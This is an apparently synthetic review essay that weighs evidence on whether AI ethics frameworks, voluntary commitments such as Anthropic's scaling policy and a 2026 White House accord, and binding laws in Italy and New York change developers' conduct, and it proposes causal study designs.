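Companies that volunteer are not representative of the rest. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the top 1,000. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Most frameworks also cover fairness far more than misalignment, so they may have influenced what companies disclose, but the risk of discrimination lawsuits could also explain the gap. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly listed.

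### OpenAI's choice of words

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* examined OpenAI's language from December 2015 to July 2025. A form of the word "ethic" appeared in only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website, and just once in 11 of those. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". In 2024 alone, the articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "risk" 386 times. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used any form of "ethic" in the main text.

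The researchers conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and so gave less attention to justice and to the communities AI affects. They also find significant ethics washing. The first conclusion is reasonable as an account of the company's vocabulary, but a finding of ethics washing needs evidence about conduct, which the study didn't collect. How often a developer writes about "safety" or "ethics" doesn't show whether it tests its systems for discrimination.

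Word counts can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. "Policy" was unusually common in OpenAI's articles in 2017 and 2018, but it mostly had its technical meaning in reinforcement learning, the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions. The researchers noticed this and separated the two meanings. "Safety" probably needs the same treatment, since it can mean anything from blocking abusive images to preventing a model from escaping human control.

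The word "ethic" appeared more often in OpenAI's research publications, in 31 of 180, and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors. The company may have adapted its wording to its readers, which is another reason not to treat a website as a record of what engineers do.

### Where concerns get lost

Interviews come closer to daily work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, spoke to 14 people who build, study or oversee AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field wants to prevent exploitation, so a lack of good intentions is not a likely explanation when principles fail to reach the product. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found four points at which a concern could disappear:

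- **Noticing it.** One investigator combined visa, travel and financial records to find signs of trafficking. Asked whether this might lead to profiling by nationality or race, he or she had almost nothing to say.
- **Judging how much it matters.** Somebody who worked on supply-chain software cared about exploited workers but explained that the company had to "drive revenue first".
- **Acting on it.** A researcher believed that responsible design required spending time with the people who would use a tool, but had neither the money nor the contacts to do so. A developer thought ethics was the responsibility of whoever used the technology.
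- **Building it in and keeping it there.** One participant designed a model that gave more weight to protecting vulnerable people, but few organisations adopted it. Other tools fell out of use when staff left.

Some concerns did change the products. One team built a chatbot for people who might be exploited and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, resets after two hours of inactivity and includes a button for leaving quickly. Another team decided not to collect workers' photographs, even though frontline staff wanted them, because of the risk to the workers. One member of that team said that being in a research institute gave them the "luxury of time".

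Each kind of loss needs a different policy response. Training might help the investigator notice profiling, but it would not give the researcher a budget. A law could stop the developer from passing all responsibility to the user. The study cannot show how common each problem is, because it had only 14 participants and relied on their descriptions of their own work rather than on observation. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) adds a little support to the findings, reporting similar complaints about weak enforcement and pressure to work quickly from interviews with nine AI practitioners in other fields.

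### Two voluntary commitments under competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out which safeguards the company will use as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

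Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace. This argument is serious because if Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, the public would face much the same risks and Anthropic would have less influence over them.

But the company could have raised the same argument in 2023, when it made the pledge, and almost any company in a close race could use it as an excuse. If every developer promised to pause only when it was well ahead, at most one could ever have to pause, and none would when the leaders were level. Such a pledge therefore gives the least protection when competition is most intense. Anthropic could also withdraw its pledge at will, as Google did with its promise on weapons.

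Anthropic kept its voluntary commitment for over two years, while doing so required relatively little sacrifice, and revised it when a pause seemed likely to require more. Removing the pledge doesn't show that the company will take greater risks, and outsiders may learn more about its work than before because the new policy adds published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

An agreement among competitors might solve part of this problem. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

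The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no way of checking whether companies kept them. How much it helps will depend on whether the auditor can publish bad results and whether a company can replace an auditor it dislikes. The accord is too recent to have produced evidence of its effects. Five of the six companies also signed the 2023 commitments, and their scores in the audit ranged from 50% to 83%, which gives researchers a rough baseline for the next audit.

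### Early evidence from binding duties

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so it does not yet allow much comparison. Older and more local laws offer some evidence.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used personal data, giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asking users to confirm their age. These changes closely matched the authority's demands, so the order almost certainly caused at least some of them. However, this is only one case, and children can easily get past the age confirmation by claiming to be older.

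A New York City law shows that a legal duty can also have little visible effect. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to choose staff have had to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The city relied heavily on complaints to enforce the law, and an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain.

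The best evidence on compulsory disclosure comes from outside AI. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to a 2021 study that Saeri and colleagues cite. Disclosure alone can therefore change conduct. But a tonne of carbon dioxide is much easier to define than fairness, and investors could compare companies' figures, which readers of the Hiroshima reports cannot do.

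Legal force therefore seems to help most when the duty is clear, somebody checks compliance and a company cannot easily decide that the duty doesn't apply to it. The Italian order had all three features, but New York's law was weak on the last two.

### What would establish cause and effect

Most of the studies do not show what developers would have done without the framework. Companies choose whether to sign, so careful ones may be overrepresented among signatories. Frameworks also borrow from existing practice. Several companies were already red-teaming their models before the White House asked them to. Since 2023, developers have also had many other reasons to change, including lawsuits, customers' demands and more capable models.

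The emissions study dealt with much of this by comparing companies under the new duty with similar companies elsewhere, before and after it began. Researchers could do the same with the AI Act's duties for recruitment software. The estimated effect would be:

(change among vendors covered by the Act) − (change among similar vendors not covered)

Suppose the share of European recruitment tools passing an independent bias test rises from 40% to 70%, while the share in a comparable group sold only in the United States rises from 40% to 55%. The estimated effect is 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers could partly check this by seeing whether their pass rates rose and fell together in earlier years.

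The researchers would have to test the products themselves, perhaps by submitting applications that differ only in the applicant's name, because published policies do not show how a tool treats people. They would also need to start well before December 2027, since vendors may prepare early. The comparison group should include only vendors with no European customers, because a vendor that sells in both markets might improve its product everywhere, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

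Random inspections would provide even more convincing evidence. No regulator can inspect every company, so it could choose some by lottery and tell them in advance. All companies would have the same legal duties, and researchers could compare the products of those expecting an inspection with the rest. They would need about 170 companies in each group to reliably detect a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 65%.

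That would work for recruitment software but not for the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies build. For those companies, researchers would need dated internal records showing what the company originally planned and whether a framework led it to delay a release, add a safeguard or cancel a product. Companies rarely publish such records, so a regulator or an outside auditor would probably have to obtain them.
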